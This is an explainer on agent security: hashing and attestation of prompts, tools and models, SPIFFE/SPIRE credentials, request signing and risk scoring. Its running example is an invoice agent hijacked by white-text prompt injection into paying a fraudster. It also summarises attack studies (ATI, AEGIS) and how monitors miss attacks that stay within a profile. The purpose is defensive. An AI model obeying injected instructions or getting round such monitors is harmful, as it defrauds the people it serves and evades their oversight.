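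The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model. It is text, so it is easy to hash. But many system prompts are templates that the software fills in with details such as today's date, which would change the hash of the finished text every day. The company can instead hash the template and treat the date as input.

A tool definition is the text that tells the model what a tool does and when to use it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that editing this text changes an agent's behaviour without changing any code or version number, and that conventional supply-chain tools don't check it. For the invoice agent, the definition of the payment tool might end with "confirm the payee first if the account is new". If somebody removes those words, the tool's code stays the same, but the definition no longer tells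 the model to check. A hash detects the edit, provided that the agent hashes the definition it received and not a copy from the developers' files. The hash doesn't show what the bank's server will do with the call.

Configuration is often stored outside the container image, so the image's hash does not cover it. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* gives the example of agent cards, which describe an agent to other agents. An attacker who replaces a card in the company's configuration store can redirect traffic or add poisoned tool definitions, and the identity system will still verify the running software. Red Hat's remedy is to sign the card at build time with Sigstore, so that developers don't have to manage long-lived signing keys.

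*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) proposes a token that identifies an agent by a single hash derived from its prompt, tools and configuration, so changing any of them gives the agent a different identity. A combined hash is compact, but on its own it shows only that something changed. With separate hashes, an on-call engineer investigating why payments have stopped could see, for example, that the prompt had changed but the tools had not, which is worth a few extra bytes.

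Memory is the worst case, because a valid signature on an entry does not show that the entry is true. The company can hash the invoice agent's notes on its suppliers and sign each entry so that nobody can alter the notes from outside undetected. But if last week's email persuaded the agent to write "new account verified by finance", the agent made that entry in the normal way and the signature is valid. The agent now reads the note as its own record.

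Every part is also checked some time before it is used. Oswal and Cadeddu list some things that can change in between: an image tag (a movable label such as "latest") now points to a different image, a dependency of a dependency has updated itself, or the model's address now routes elsewhere. The company can avoid the tag problem by naming images by their hash, but it cannot do the same for a model on somebody else's machine.

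### When the provider runs the model

If the invoice agent calls a model over the internet, the company only sends and receives text, so it has no weights to hash. It also can't challenge the provider's server for evidence unless the provider has built a way to do so. Normally it has only the version name it put in the request, perhaps repeated in the reply, and that name is a claim by the provider.

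Google's security guidance reflects this division. Its control for keeping models and data intact applies to model creators, and to model consumers only "if storing models". A company that rents a model through an interface does not store the model, so it has nothing to apply the control to.

The company can still ask for a fixed version instead of a general name that moves to the newest release, which reduces accidental changes. But the provider can still alter a safety filter, or the numerical precision at which the model runs, without changing the fixed name, and the customer may not find out. Otsuka and colleagues also note that a model card, the usual document describing a model's training and intended use, carries no cryptographic guarantee that the model in service is the one on the card.

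To check whether the model has been replaced, the company could send it the same hundred old invoices every morning and compare the answers. This would catch a crude substitution, but Otsuka and colleagues argue that behaviour cannot serve as an identity signal because the same weights can give different outputs for the same input. A changed answer may be chance, and a different model might answer all hundred correctly. The test is still worth running because it checks whether the model reads invoices properly, which is most of what the company wants from it.

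The stronger option is attestation by the provider, which would run the model inside TEEs and return signed evidence covering the processor, the GPU and a hash of the weights. The customer could then confirm, without seeing the weights, that those in use are the ones it tested earlier. Someone other than the provider must be able to examine the software that loads the weights, because that software computes the hash. The provider also has the physical access needed to install an interposer, so attestation protects the customer well against a provider's mistakes or a rogue engineer working remotely, but less well against a provider determined to cheat.

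Without such evidence, the invoice company can rely only on a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes. It should mark the model as "stated by the provider" in its inventory, because "verified" would mislead the next auditor.

### Checking the parts before the model runs

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, combine several of these checks into one checkpoint and attack it. The checkpoint runs in ordinary code outside the agent's model and has five layers. The identity and trust layers check the caller's key and certificate, the attestation layer checks the agent's set-up, the policy layer checks each tool call, and the accountability layer keeps a signed log. Every layer except the accountability layer can refuse a request.

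The attestation layer compares three things with values recorded when the developers set the agent up:

1. The running model, against the approved model.
2. The pinned tools (those the developers have fixed in advance), against the approved code.
3. A SHA-256 hash of the system prompt, against the hash of the approved prompt.

If any of them differs, the checkpoint refuses the request before the model runs.

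Nguyen and Husain built a simulation of eight organisations whose agents handle student records, and used two of them for the security tests. They wrote 14 attacks and ran each with five wordings on five models, three times over, which makes 75 trials per attack (slightly fewer for three attacks, after framework errors). They then switched on the layers one at a time. A panel of five language models judged whether each attack had failed. These are the results that bear on measurement:

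| Attack | Stopped with no defence | Stopped with attestation on |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model for another | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned version | 79% | 100% |
| Someone alters the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Hidden instructions in the data the agent reads | 51% | 52% |

Across all 14 attacks, the share stopped rose from 43% with no defence to 84% with every blocking layer on, but the researchers inferred some of the values behind these figures. For the 11 attacks they measured at every stage, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before (92%, against 91%), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

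The models were old or small, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the no-defence column is a poor guide to what current models would refuse. The three results of 100% depend much less on the model and are close to guaranteed, because the code compares two values and stops on a mismatch before the model does anything. The model swap is more informative. Without attestation, nothing stopped it in any trial, because the substitute model did its job and the agent's key and certificate were still valid.

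The result does not cover a dishonest host. Nguyen and Husain state that their checks are comparisons and hashes run in a simulation, inside the same process as the agent, not signed reports from hardware. The checks do not measure the container image or the machine. In their released software package, the calling agent's host does send a signed report for the receiving organisation to check, but a compromised host could falsify it. The results above come from the simulation, not the package.

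Two details would also need work before a company used the design for payments. The tool check compares the names of the module and function, so, as described, it would miss an attacker who rewrote the function but kept both names. A hash of the code would catch that change. The simulation checks an agent's set-up only where a request first enters the federation, so agents further down the chain go unchecked.

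A small launcher could provide the missing link to hardware. The machine would measure the launcher at startup like any other file. The launcher would then hash the prompt, tool definitions and configuration, and extend a TPM or TEE register with each hash before starting the agent. An edit to the stored prompt would show up at the next start, just as the edited program file did. Nguyen and Husain mention hardware-backed attestation as a possible improvement but have not built it.

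### An email has no reference value

The 52% in the last row of the table is the important number for the invoice agent. In that attack, a hidden instruction in notes about a student told the agent to output a token of the attacker's choosing. Results for attacks that none of the layers addressed varied by 10 to 25 points between runs, which the researchers treat as noise, so the change from 51% to 52% means that attestation had no effect. The only protection came from the models. Two of them never stopped the attack, and another stopped it 93% of the time.

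The same thing happens in the £20,000 example. Every part that has a reference value, from the host to the system prompt, matches it, but the agent still follows the instructions written in white text in the email.

The company could also hash the email, but it would have no reference value to compare the hash with. Reference values exist only for things somebody has already approved, and the agent's job is to read emails that nobody has read yet.

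Attestation is usually considered useful for conventional payment software, even though that software also reads untrusted invoices. Fixed code treats the characters in a certain field as an account number, and those characters can't also cancel the rule about phoning the supplier. If an attacker finds a way to make a document run as code, as with the faulty PDF reader, a patch closes the hole. A language model, however, receives the company's instructions and the supplier's email as text in the same context, so the email can influence which tool the agent calls next, and no patch exists for this. Measuring an agent's program therefore provides much less evidence of what the agent will do.

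Otsuka and colleagues argue that today's mechanisms authenticate an agent's container but not its content. They add that even a perfectly authenticated agent can act outside its mandate as soon as authentication finishes, because of an injection, a mistaken tool call or a change in the model's behaviour between versions. Their first claim is now slightly too broad, since ATI checks part of the content, but this does not affect the second.

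Attestation still makes the list of tools reliable when an agent is hijacked. If the approved invoice agent can read email and pay invoices but has no tool for sending email, instructions hidden in white type can't make it forward the inbox to a stranger by email, and the attested tool list shows that nobody has added such a tool.

### Attesting what the agent does

If the approved program can behave badly, an obvious solution is to attest its behaviour too. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents on shared supercomputers with a system called AEGIS. AEGIS cannot prevent every injection, so it is designed to detect what a hijacked agent does next.

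1. Someone writes a profile of what the job needs: which files the agent may read, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may run and how much data it may send. A language model can draft the profile from a description of the task, though the researchers want a human to review it where the stakes are high.
2. AEGIS signs the profile and binds it to the job's number in the cluster's scheduler, so that an attacker cannot substitute a looser one.
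3. Probes in the operating system's kernel record the agent's system calls, the requests a program makes to open a file, connect to an address or start another program.
4. Every second, the machine sends a signed bundle of these records to a central verifier.
5. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile. It also looks for links between agents, such as one writing a file that another reads soon afterwards.
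6. Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS slows the job, cuts its access to shared storage, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks on a real machine, three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them every time.

| Attack | What broke the profile | Data sent before detection (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in a file on shared storage | A forbidden file and an unapproved address | 68 bytes |
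| Instructions left in a shared temporary folder by another user's job | A network rule | 50 bytes |
| A compromised tool | A sensitive file, and data leaving the machine | 519 bytes |
| Two agents passing data between them | A forbidden file, and one agent reading what the other wrote | 503 bytes |

Detection took about half a second. That figure mostly reflects the experiment's design, because each attack began halfway through a one-second interval. With ten-second intervals, detection took five seconds.

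The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor at the one-second setting. The probes added more overhead. In tests that only opened or read files, they made opening take 24% longer and reading 28% longer, which the researchers regard as an upper bound. In a separate simulated study of larger workloads, 14 of 16 configurations stayed below 5% overhead.

In a controlled replay of the same attacks, three conventional defences (monitoring for data leaks, auditing files and strict sandboxing) each caught two of the four, and analysing each agent's activity separately caught none. AEGIS again caught all four, but only with an optional layer, off by default, that searches for known injection phrases. Without it, AEGIS missed the compromised tool. The same team wrote both the attacks and the rules, so the four detections show that AEGIS works on violations its designers expected, but not how it would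 fare against someone trying to stay inside the profile.

The system raised no false alarms across six harmless workflows, which is encouraging, but those workflows contained only 42 actions. If those actions are a fair sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 7% per action. At that rate, an invoice agent that takes 200 actions a day would trigger about 14 false alarms daily, and operators would soon turn the system off.

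AEGIS also assumes that the kernel and the software collecting the records are trustworthy. Evidence from a TPM can support part of that assumption by showing that the machine started with the approved kernel, so the two kinds of attestation complement each other.

### What the record would show about the payment

Suppose the company runs the same kind of probes on the invoice agent. For both the fraudulent payment and an honest one, the record shows that the agent opened an email, opened a PDF, connected to the bank and sent a few hundred bytes. The account number is not in the record because the agent normally encrypts its request before handing it to the operating system.

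The probes would work better against a different injection. If the white text told the agent to upload the supplier list to an unknown server, the connection would deviate from the profile and AEGIS could end the job within about a second, though some of the list might already have been sent.

To catch the payment, the company has to record tool calls instead of system calls, so that the payee and the amount are visible, and it needs a rule about them. It could allow payments only to accounts already on file, which would make the new account a violation. This works, but the protection comes from the rule rather than the attestation, since the rule would block the fraud even if nobody signed a record of it. A looser rule, allowing a new account when the invoice supports it, fails because the fraudster wrote the invoice. Li and colleagues concede that, in general, actions that fall within a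 gap in the profile are not violations.

Timing matters more for AI agents than on a supercomputer. Stopping a thief half a second and 500 bytes into copying a large dataset prevents almost all of the harm, but a bank transfer does all its damage in one call. AEGIS detects violations after they happen, and Li and colleagues say that some resources may need stronger inline checks. For a payment, that means deciding whether to allow the call before the agent sends it.

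A careful attacker can also keep to the rules. For example, a genuine supplier, on file for years, could add £3,000 to an invoice and hide a line in it saying that the purchasing manager agreed to the increase by phone. The payee is approved, the amount is under the limit, every measurement matches, and the agent's behaviour fits its profile. A signed record would help a later investigation by proving that this agent, on this machine, running this code, made a payment that the rules allowed, but it would not prove that the phone call took place. The agent cannot tell that from the invoice either.

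## Issuing the agent's credential and proving it on every call

The company needs a system that gives the invoice agent a credential only after checking the agent's program and the machine it runs on. In a SPIFFE system, the credential contains the workload's name, written as an address such as spiffe://acme.example/finance/invoice-agent. The first part, acme.example, identifies the trust domain, which is all the machines and programs that get their names from one authority, in this case the company.

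SPIRE consists of a server and agents. The server signs credentials and stores the rules about which workload may have which name. A SPIRE agent runs on every machine that hosts workloads and gives them their credentials. The SPIRE agent is an ordinary background program with no language model in it.

### How SPIRE issues an SVID

An administrator first writes a registration entry, which pairs a name with selectors, the properties a process must have to receive that name. In the example below, the company runs its containers with Kubernetes, an orchestrator that starts and stops containers across many machines.

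| Part of the entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | spiffe://acme.example/finance/invoice-agent |
| Parent | The SPIRE agent on payments server 3 |
| Selector | Kubernetes namespace (a named group of containers): finance |
| Selector | Kubernetes service account: invoice-agent |
| Selector | Hash of the container image: 9f2c… |

SPIRE grants the name only to a process that matches every selector in the entry, as Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE* explains. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the rest of the procedure:

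1. The SPIRE agent starts and proves to the SPIRE server which machine it is on. On a server rented from Amazon, it sends an identity document that Amazon supplies, and the SPIRE server checks the document with Amazon.
2. The SPIRE server gives the SPIRE agent an SVID of its own, then sends it the registration entries for that machine.
3. For each entry, the SPIRE agent creates a key pair and sends the server a signing request. The server returns a signed certificate, which is the workload's SVID, and the SPIRE agent stores it.
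4. The invoice agent starts, connects to the SPIRE agent through a local socket that only programs on the same machine can reach, and requests its SVID. It presents no password or key.
5. The SPIRE agent gets the caller's process number from the operating system's kernel. It then queries the kernel and Kubernetes for the properties of that process.
6. The SPIRE agent compares those properties with the registration entries. If they match, it hands over the stored SVID and the private key.

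The invoice agent's container therefore holds no secret before it starts, and a thief who copies the image finds no password in it.

The company chooses how long an SVID lasts. If it chooses one hour, the SPIRE agent fetches a replacement, with a new key, before the hour is up. If an administrator deletes the registration entry, the replacements stop and the last SVID expires within an hour.

### Who vouches for the process

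SPIRE's documentation calls step 1 "node attestation", which covers the machine, and step 5 "workload attestation", which covers the process. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from the CNCF, which hosts the project, makes the same distinction. Neither step requires hardware evidence.

In step 5, the information comes from software. Evertrust, a certificate software vendor, lists the properties a SPIRE agent can collect, including the user account, the service account, the image hash and the hash of the program file. The kernel or Kubernetes supplies all of these. An intruder who controls the kernel can therefore make any process on that machine look like the invoice agent, and the SPIRE agent will give that process the payment identity.

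Step 1 can use a TPM, but it can also use much weaker proof:

| Proof that the SPIRE agent offers | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Join token | Somebody with access to the SPIRE server gave this machine a one-time code |
| Kubernetes service account token | The machine belongs to the company's Kubernetes cluster |
| Cloud identity document | The cloud provider recognises the virtual machine |
| Existing certificate | The machine holds a key that somebody put there earlier |
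| Private key in a TPM or hardware security module | The machine has access to a particular chip |

Even the last row identifies only the chip. A machine with the right TPM and an altered kernel still holds the right key, so it passes unless a verifier also checks the register values. A supplier who advertises "attested workload identity" could mean any of the five rows, and a buyer should find out which.

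SPIRE limits the damage from a compromised machine by sending each SPIRE agent only the entries for its own machine. An intruder on the company's web server therefore gets the web server's identities but not the invoice agent's. This protection disappears if an administrator writes an entry that lets the invoice agent run on any machine in the cluster, which is tempting because Kubernetes moves containers between machines to balance the load. Reserving two or three machines for payments gives up some flexibility but leaves far fewer places where an intruder can get the payment identity.

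### What the top tier adds

An engineer can write a custom SPIRE plugin that sends the TPM's signed registers to a verifier and admits the SPIRE agent only once the registers match the reference values. If the measurements cover the kernel, the Kubernetes software and the SPIRE agent, the information those components provide about a process is more trustworthy, at least until somebody exploits a bug after startup. A company that doesn't trust the host can run the SPIRE agent and the invoice agent together in a confidential virtual machine and have the plugin check TEE evidence.

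In the procedure above, the SPIRE agent creates the private key and passes it to the invoice agent, which keeps it in ordinary memory. A TPM used in step 1 does not protect that copy. Anthropic's top tier requires keys to be kept in a TPM or hardware security module. To meet it, the company must have the chip create the key and perform each signature, so that the invoice agent never holds the key. TPMs sign slowly, but that won't matter for an agent that pays a few dozen invoices a day.

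A key in the memory of a confidential virtual machine is a weaker alternative. The host can't read it (except through the attacks on TEEs), but an attacker who exploits the PDF reader inside the virtual machine could copy the key and use it elsewhere.

### From "attestation" to "posture assessment"

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the main attempt to standardise this for AI agents. It is an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft written by employees of Defakto Security, Amazon's cloud division, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. The draft treats an AI agent as a workload and combines existing standards instead of inventing a protocol. It names agents in the format defined by WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity, and SPIFFE names already fit that format.

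In version 00, from March 2026, Kasselman and colleagues gave attestation its own section and layer, and called it "the identity-proofing mechanism for AI agents". Version 03, from July, has neither. The material now comes under issuing credentials and is called "posture assessment", which means evaluating signals about the agent, its software and its surroundings. Those signals can include TEE evidence and software measurements, but also the orchestrator's records or an assertion by the operator. Kasselman and colleagues require no particular mechanism, evidence format or verifier, and they treat hardware protection for keys as optional.

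The change is smaller than it looks, because the March version also left the choice of mechanism open and already accepted an operator's assertion. The new term, "posture assessment", is more accurate because it doesn't imply signed measurements, and much of what SPIRE calls attestation involves none. The term also suits agents on employees' laptops. The minutes of a WIMSE meeting on 3 June (Stride and Richer, 2026, *WIMSE Interim*) record a suggestion that companies could use their device-management software to assess posture on those laptops.

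But the change also lets a supplier comply fully with the draft without any hardware evidence. A company that needs the top tier has to require that evidence in its own policy.

Since July, the working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims, according to the IETF's record of 9 September. At the June meeting, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but complained that it read like a "shopping list of standards". He wanted the editors to explain where the WIMSE standards stop and where OAuth, the common standard for delegated access, becomes necessary. The criticism is fair because an engineer can follow the July version and still be left with several combinations of tokens that other companies' systems may not accept.

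### One name or many

At month-end, the company might run six copies of the invoice agent, all of which match the same registration entry and receive the same name. Two copies on one machine can receive the same certificate and key, because the SPIRE agent stores one SVID for the entry. If one copy reads the fraudulent email and pays £20,000, the bank's log shows that "invoice-agent" paid, but not which copy.

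The case for a shared name is mostly practical. The copies run the same code with the same permissions, so one rule at the bank covers them all, and nobody has to register a new identity whenever the orchestrator starts another copy. Stricter schemes can also backfire. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes platforms where customers create agents for each channel, repository or pipeline. The person who creates an agent usually can't set up credentials at the outside services it will use, so nobody does, and all the customer's agents end up sharing one credential.

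Separate names are meant to help after something goes wrong. An investigator wants to know which copy read the email and what else it read, and the security team wants to cut off that copy without stopping the other five. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026, argues that shared credentials create accountability gaps, particularly in financial transactions, where nobody should be able to deny later that they made a request. It recommends giving agents unique identifiers and credentials tied to the user or system that operates them. OWASP's draft likewise called for a cryptographic identity for each agent instance.

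NIST has not yet settled how narrowly to define an agent's identity. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* whether the data in an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether an identity should be tied to specific hardware, software or organisational boundaries. It received more than 600 responses.

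On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent is to be treated as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. An agent therefore can't borrow the clerk's login, but six copies of one program could still count as one agent or as six. Kasselman and colleagues also leave this unclear, because they require exactly one identifier per agent but don't say what counts as one agent.

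Carleton proposes a solution in an exploratory draft that does not represent the position of his employer, Anthropic. The platform that hosts the agents gives each one an opaque identifier that never changes and is never reassigned. It then signs a short statement containing the identifier and some properties, such as the agent's group and role. An outside service sets up trust in the platform once and then accepts agents that are new to it. The service bases permissions on the properties and logs the identifier.

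This separation of permission from attribution looks right for the invoice agent too. The six copies can share one name for the bank's rules to use, and each credential can carry an instance number for the bank's logs, since the IETF draft allows extra attributes in credentials. A new identity for every task seems excessive, because a token for a single payment can limit a task more precisely. However, Carleton's current draft would not meet the top tier, because it leaves runtime attestation out of scope and does not yet include proof of possession.

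Sub-agents need separate names whenever their permissions should differ. Suppose the invoice agent starts a helper that only reads PDFs. If the helper shares the invoice agent's name, an attacker who exploits the helper can use that identity to make payments. If the helper has its own name and no payment rights, the bank will refuse the attacker's payment requests.

NIST acknowledges that current standards do not fully meet all ten principles. It plans a practice guide with worked implementations, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* showed in November that the centre was still collecting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order requires US federal agencies to write in place of AI. It helps to know this when searching for the documents.)

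### Keeping credentials away from the model

The July version of the IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues forbids giving the language model any access to the agent's credentials, or to others that its tools may need, because an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model disclose them. This rule was missing from the March version's section on issuing credentials.

The rule is easy to follow in an agent with a fixed set of tools. The model outputs a tool call containing an account number and an amount. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, then attaches the credentials and sends the request. An instruction in the invoice's white text to copy the access token into the payment reference fails because the model's context contains no token.

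An agent that can run commands is harder to secure because SPIRE gives an SVID to any process that matches the selectors, and the process doesn't have to present a secret. If the invoice agent has a tool that runs commands inside its container, a command written by the model runs in the same namespace as the harness, with the same service account and image, so it can connect to the same socket and receive the same SVID and private key.

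The company can prevent this by running the harness under its own user account, adding that account as a selector, and running the model's commands under a different account. Bu (2026) argued for a similar separation in a reply to Sheffer's review on the working group's mailing list. If an injection compromises the part that plans in natural language, the part that uses credentials can still enforce a narrower set of permissions.

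A hijacked model can still request the £20,000 payment, of course, and the harness will attach a valid token to that request.

### Mutual TLS and its proxies

With an SVID in certificate form, the invoice agent can prove its identity while it opens the connection. In mutual TLS, the agent and the bank exchange certificates, and each proves that it holds the matching private key. The bank can then attribute everything the agent sends over that connection to the name in the agent's certificate.

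This works well if the agent connects directly to the program that decides whether to allow the call, but agents at a bank rarely do. A load balancer or gateway usually ends the encrypted connection at the edge of the bank's network and opens a new one to the payments service. The payments service then receives the gateway's certificate instead of the invoice agent's.

If the gateway passes on the agent's name in a header, the payments service has to trust the gateway, and anyone who can reach the service directly can write the same header. The company may also have its own outbound proxy, which breaks the connection between the agent and the service a second time. Kasselman and colleagues recommend proving identity in the request itself wherever intermediaries interrupt the connection.

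### Proof inside the request

The WIMSE group's approach starts with a workload identity token, which, like a certificate, binds the agent's name to a public key. The agent must prove that it holds the matching private key. SPIFFE includes a version of this token among its SVID formats. SPIFFE's older token format, the JWT-SVID, contains no public key and is a bearer credential, so a company that picks it for convenience loses proof of possession.

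The agent can supply the proof in either of two ways. It can attach a proof token, a small signed document with these fields:

- *aud*, the service that should accept it
- *exp*, the time it expires
- *jti*, a unique number, so that the service can refuse a second use
- *wth*, a hash of the workload identity token, so that nobody can pair the proof with a different identity

The proof token can also include hashes of other tokens that travel with it.

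The other way is to sign the HTTP message itself. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the signature must cover parts of the request such as the method, path, body digest and workload identity token.

For a payment, the signed message is the better choice because the amount and account number are in the body, which none of the four fields above covers. A compromised proxy could change the account number without invalidating the proof token. If the agent signs the message, any change to the body alters the digest and the bank rejects the request.

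The engineer still has to check what the signature covers. The March version of the draft said that the signed "request-target" would "likely cover what you'd expect". The July version replaced that remark with a warning that the field normally contains only the path and query, not the host. If the signature doesn't cover the host, a payment signed for the bank's test server might also be valid on its live one.

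Unlike mutual TLS, proof inside the request is not tied to the connection, so someone who copies a complete signed request can send it again over another connection. The bank has to limit this with short expiry times and a check for repeated request numbers.

### The person behind the payment

The credentials described so far identify only the program. If the accounts manager has authorised the invoice agent to pay suppliers on her behalf, the bank should also know this, and she shouldn't have to give the agent her password.

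OAuth handles this by having the invoice agent send the accounts manager's browser to an authorisation server, where she logs in and approves a limited set of rights. The server returns a code, which the agent redeems for an access token. The agent must authenticate with its own workload credential to redeem the code, so nobody else can use a stolen one. The access token names the agent in one field and the accounts manager in another, so a policy engine can check their permissions separately, as OWASP called for in its draft. If the agent isn't acting for a particular person, it can request a token in its own name, and the bank's record will show no person.

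The company and the bank probably run separate authorisation servers. If so, the agent uses token exchange, which swaps one token for another with a different destination or narrower rights. It exchanges its current token for a signed grant, then presents the grant to the bank's authorisation server, which issues an access token for the bank's interface.

Ordinary access tokens describe rights in broad terms, such as "payments". NIST points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows much finer permissions. A token could then allow one payment of up to £20,000 to one named account, which is close to what Hardt wanted from the permission itself. Somebody other than the agent has to decide which accounts go into the token, so the difficulty is organisational.

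Inside the bank, the payment passes through several services, perhaps a fraud check, a ledger and a notifier. If each service passes the access token to the next, an intruder who finds it in one service's log can use it to order a different payment. Kasselman and colleagues therefore recommend that the first service exchange the access token for a transaction token. The new token carries the amount, details of the caller and a unique transaction number, and it cannot be used for another transaction or a different amount.

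Transaction tokens normally stay within one trust domain. The invoice company can use them among its own services but can't assume the bank will accept them. At the June meeting, Kasselman mentioned use across domains as work the group might take on.

Human approval has to produce a token as well. Under the draft, clicking "approve" in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorisation, because the authorisation server makes that decision. The server can send a request to the accounts manager's phone and issue a grant once she agrees. The draft acknowledges that the existing protocol for this is poorly suited to cases where approval becomes necessary halfway through a task.

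### The £20,000 call, field by field

The agent reads the supplier's email at 10:01 and sends the payment at 10:02. In this example, whose names and times are invented, the bank accepts signed messages and the accounts manager has approved payments of up to £25,000 each.

| Part of the call | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Workload identity token, from the SPIRE server | Name | spiffe://acme.example/finance/invoice-agent |
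| | Public key | The invoice agent's |
| | Expiry | 10:40 |
| Access token, from the bank's authorisation server | *client_id*, the program | spiffe://acme.example/finance/invoice-agent |
| | *sub*, the person | The accounts manager |
| | *aud*, the destination | The bank's payments interface |
| | Rights | Pay suppliers, at most £25,000 per payment |
| | *exp*, the expiry | 10:10 |
| Request body | Amount | £20,000 |
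| | Payee | The new account |
| | Reference | The invoice number |
| Signature, from the invoice agent's key | Covers | Method, host, path, digest of the body, both tokens |
| | Unique number | 8c1f07 |
| | Expiry | 10:02:30 |

The bank checks the workload identity token against the company's published key, then uses the public key inside the token to check the signature. It computes the digest of the body and compares it with the digest in the request. It confirms that it hasn't seen the number 8c1f07 before and that both tokens name the same program. Finally, it reads the rights and finds that £20,000 is within the limit.

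The first service at the bank then exchanges the access token for a transaction token, which records the £20,000 amount, the new account and a transaction number, and expires within a minute or so. The transaction token protects the new account number from tampering all the way to the ledger, even if the account belongs to a fraudster.

### What a thief can do with each credential

NIST notes that keys and tokens often lie unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. This is what a thief could do at 10:02 with each credential from the example, or with the alternatives to it:

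| What the thief copies | What the thief can do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Anything the key allows, from anywhere | Until somebody revokes it |
| JWT-SVID | Act as the invoice agent at any service that accepts it | Until it expires |
| Access token that the bank accepts without proof | Make any payment of up to £25,000 | Eight minutes |
| Access token that the bank accepts only with proof | Nothing | |
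| Workload identity token without its private key | Nothing | |
| Workload identity token with its private key | Act as the invoice agent from any computer | 38 minutes, plus the life of any access token obtained in that time |
| Complete signed request | Repeat the same payment, if the bank doesn't check for repeats | 30 seconds |
| Transaction token | Repeat the same step inside the bank, if nothing there checks for repeats | About a minute |
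| Signed statement from Carleton's scheme | Obtain access tokens as that agent | Five minutes in the draft's sample |

If a stolen credential is valid for eight minutes, a script that makes one payment a second could make 480 payments before it expires. At £25,000 each, they would come to £12 million unless the bank also limits the total. Short expiry times work much better against a thief who finds the credential in yesterday's log than against one who reads it from live traffic. Proof of possession protects against both, provided that the bank requires it.

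The static key most likely to remain in the invoice agent is the one for its model provider. Participants in the June WIMSE meeting shared documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake on workload identity federation, in which a workload exchanges its existing credential for one the outside service accepts. Once the company sets up federation, it can delete the key.

Nobody can copy a private key out of a TPM, but an intruder on the machine can have the chip sign requests with future dates. These requests would work after the intruder has gone, until the workload identity token expires at 10:40. The bank can prevent this by requiring each signature to include a nonce it has just issued.

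Theft of the SPIRE server's signing key would do more damage than theft of any of these credentials, because that key signs every SVID in the trust domain. A thief could use it to issue a valid identity in any name, even for a program that has never run on the company's machines. A forged identity remains valid until the company replaces the key and the bank stops trusting the old one, so the company should put this key in a hardware security module before the invoice agent's key.

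## Scoring the risk of a single tool call

Every credential on the £20,000 call is valid, so the bank knows which program is paying, on whose behalf and how much, but not whether the payment is legitimate. A scoring component estimates that from facts about this call and passes the estimate to the policy decision point.

Vendors and standards bodies use "risk score" for several quantities. Some scores estimate the chance that a call is illegitimate, while others rate an agent's recent conduct or the severity of a flaw in its software. A company that bases its payment rules on the wrong score will make poor decisions however carefully it tunes the thresholds.

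### Access decisions as guesses

Traditional access control allows or denies each request using rules fixed in advance. For example, under the multi-level security used for classified documents, a person cleared for Secret may read Secret files but not Top Secret ones, even if the need is urgent. Risk-adaptive access control instead estimates the risk of each request and lets the organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate at the time.

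Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, worked out such a system at IBM with staff from the US Department of Defense. They complained that rigid rules stopped analysts from sharing information, so people made exceptions by hand and nobody kept count of the risk. In their view every access decision is a guess about the future, and a system should handle the guess openly. Their basic formula is:

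risk = probability of damage × value of damage

When a person reads a document, the damage is the loss if it leaks. The probability combines a deliberate leak (P1) with a slip of the tongue (P2), treated as independent events:

P = P1 + P2 − P1P2

P1 depends on how tempting the document is. Cheng and colleagues measure this with a temptation index, TI, and turn the index into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

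TI = a^(ol − sl) / (m − ol)

P1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(TI − mid)))

Here *ol* is the document's sensitivity level and *sl* is the reader's clearance level. The constant *a* sets how fast value grows with each level, and *m* is a level so sensitive that no machine should decide. The curve reaches one half when TI equals *mid*, and *k* sets its steepness.

The following numbers are invented. The reader is cleared to level 3, a = 10, m = 6, k = 1 and mid = 5, and the probability of a slip is zero.

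| Document level | Temptation index | Probability of a leak | Value | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.7% | 100 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.9% | 1,000 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 50% | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The old rule would allow the first two documents and refuse the third. Cheng and colleagues set two boundaries instead. The system allows anything below the soft boundary and refuses anything above the hard one. It allows access between the two with precautions, such as extra auditing, and deducts the excess risk from the reader's personal risk budget, which works like a line of credit. With a soft boundary of 50 and a hard one of 10,000, the third document would use 4,950 units of this reader's budget.

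Cheng and colleagues admit that the probabilities are guesses, and require only that the probability rise with the index. Moving *mid* from 5 to 6 cuts the third risk from 5,000 to about 2,700, and nothing in the model determines which figure is right.

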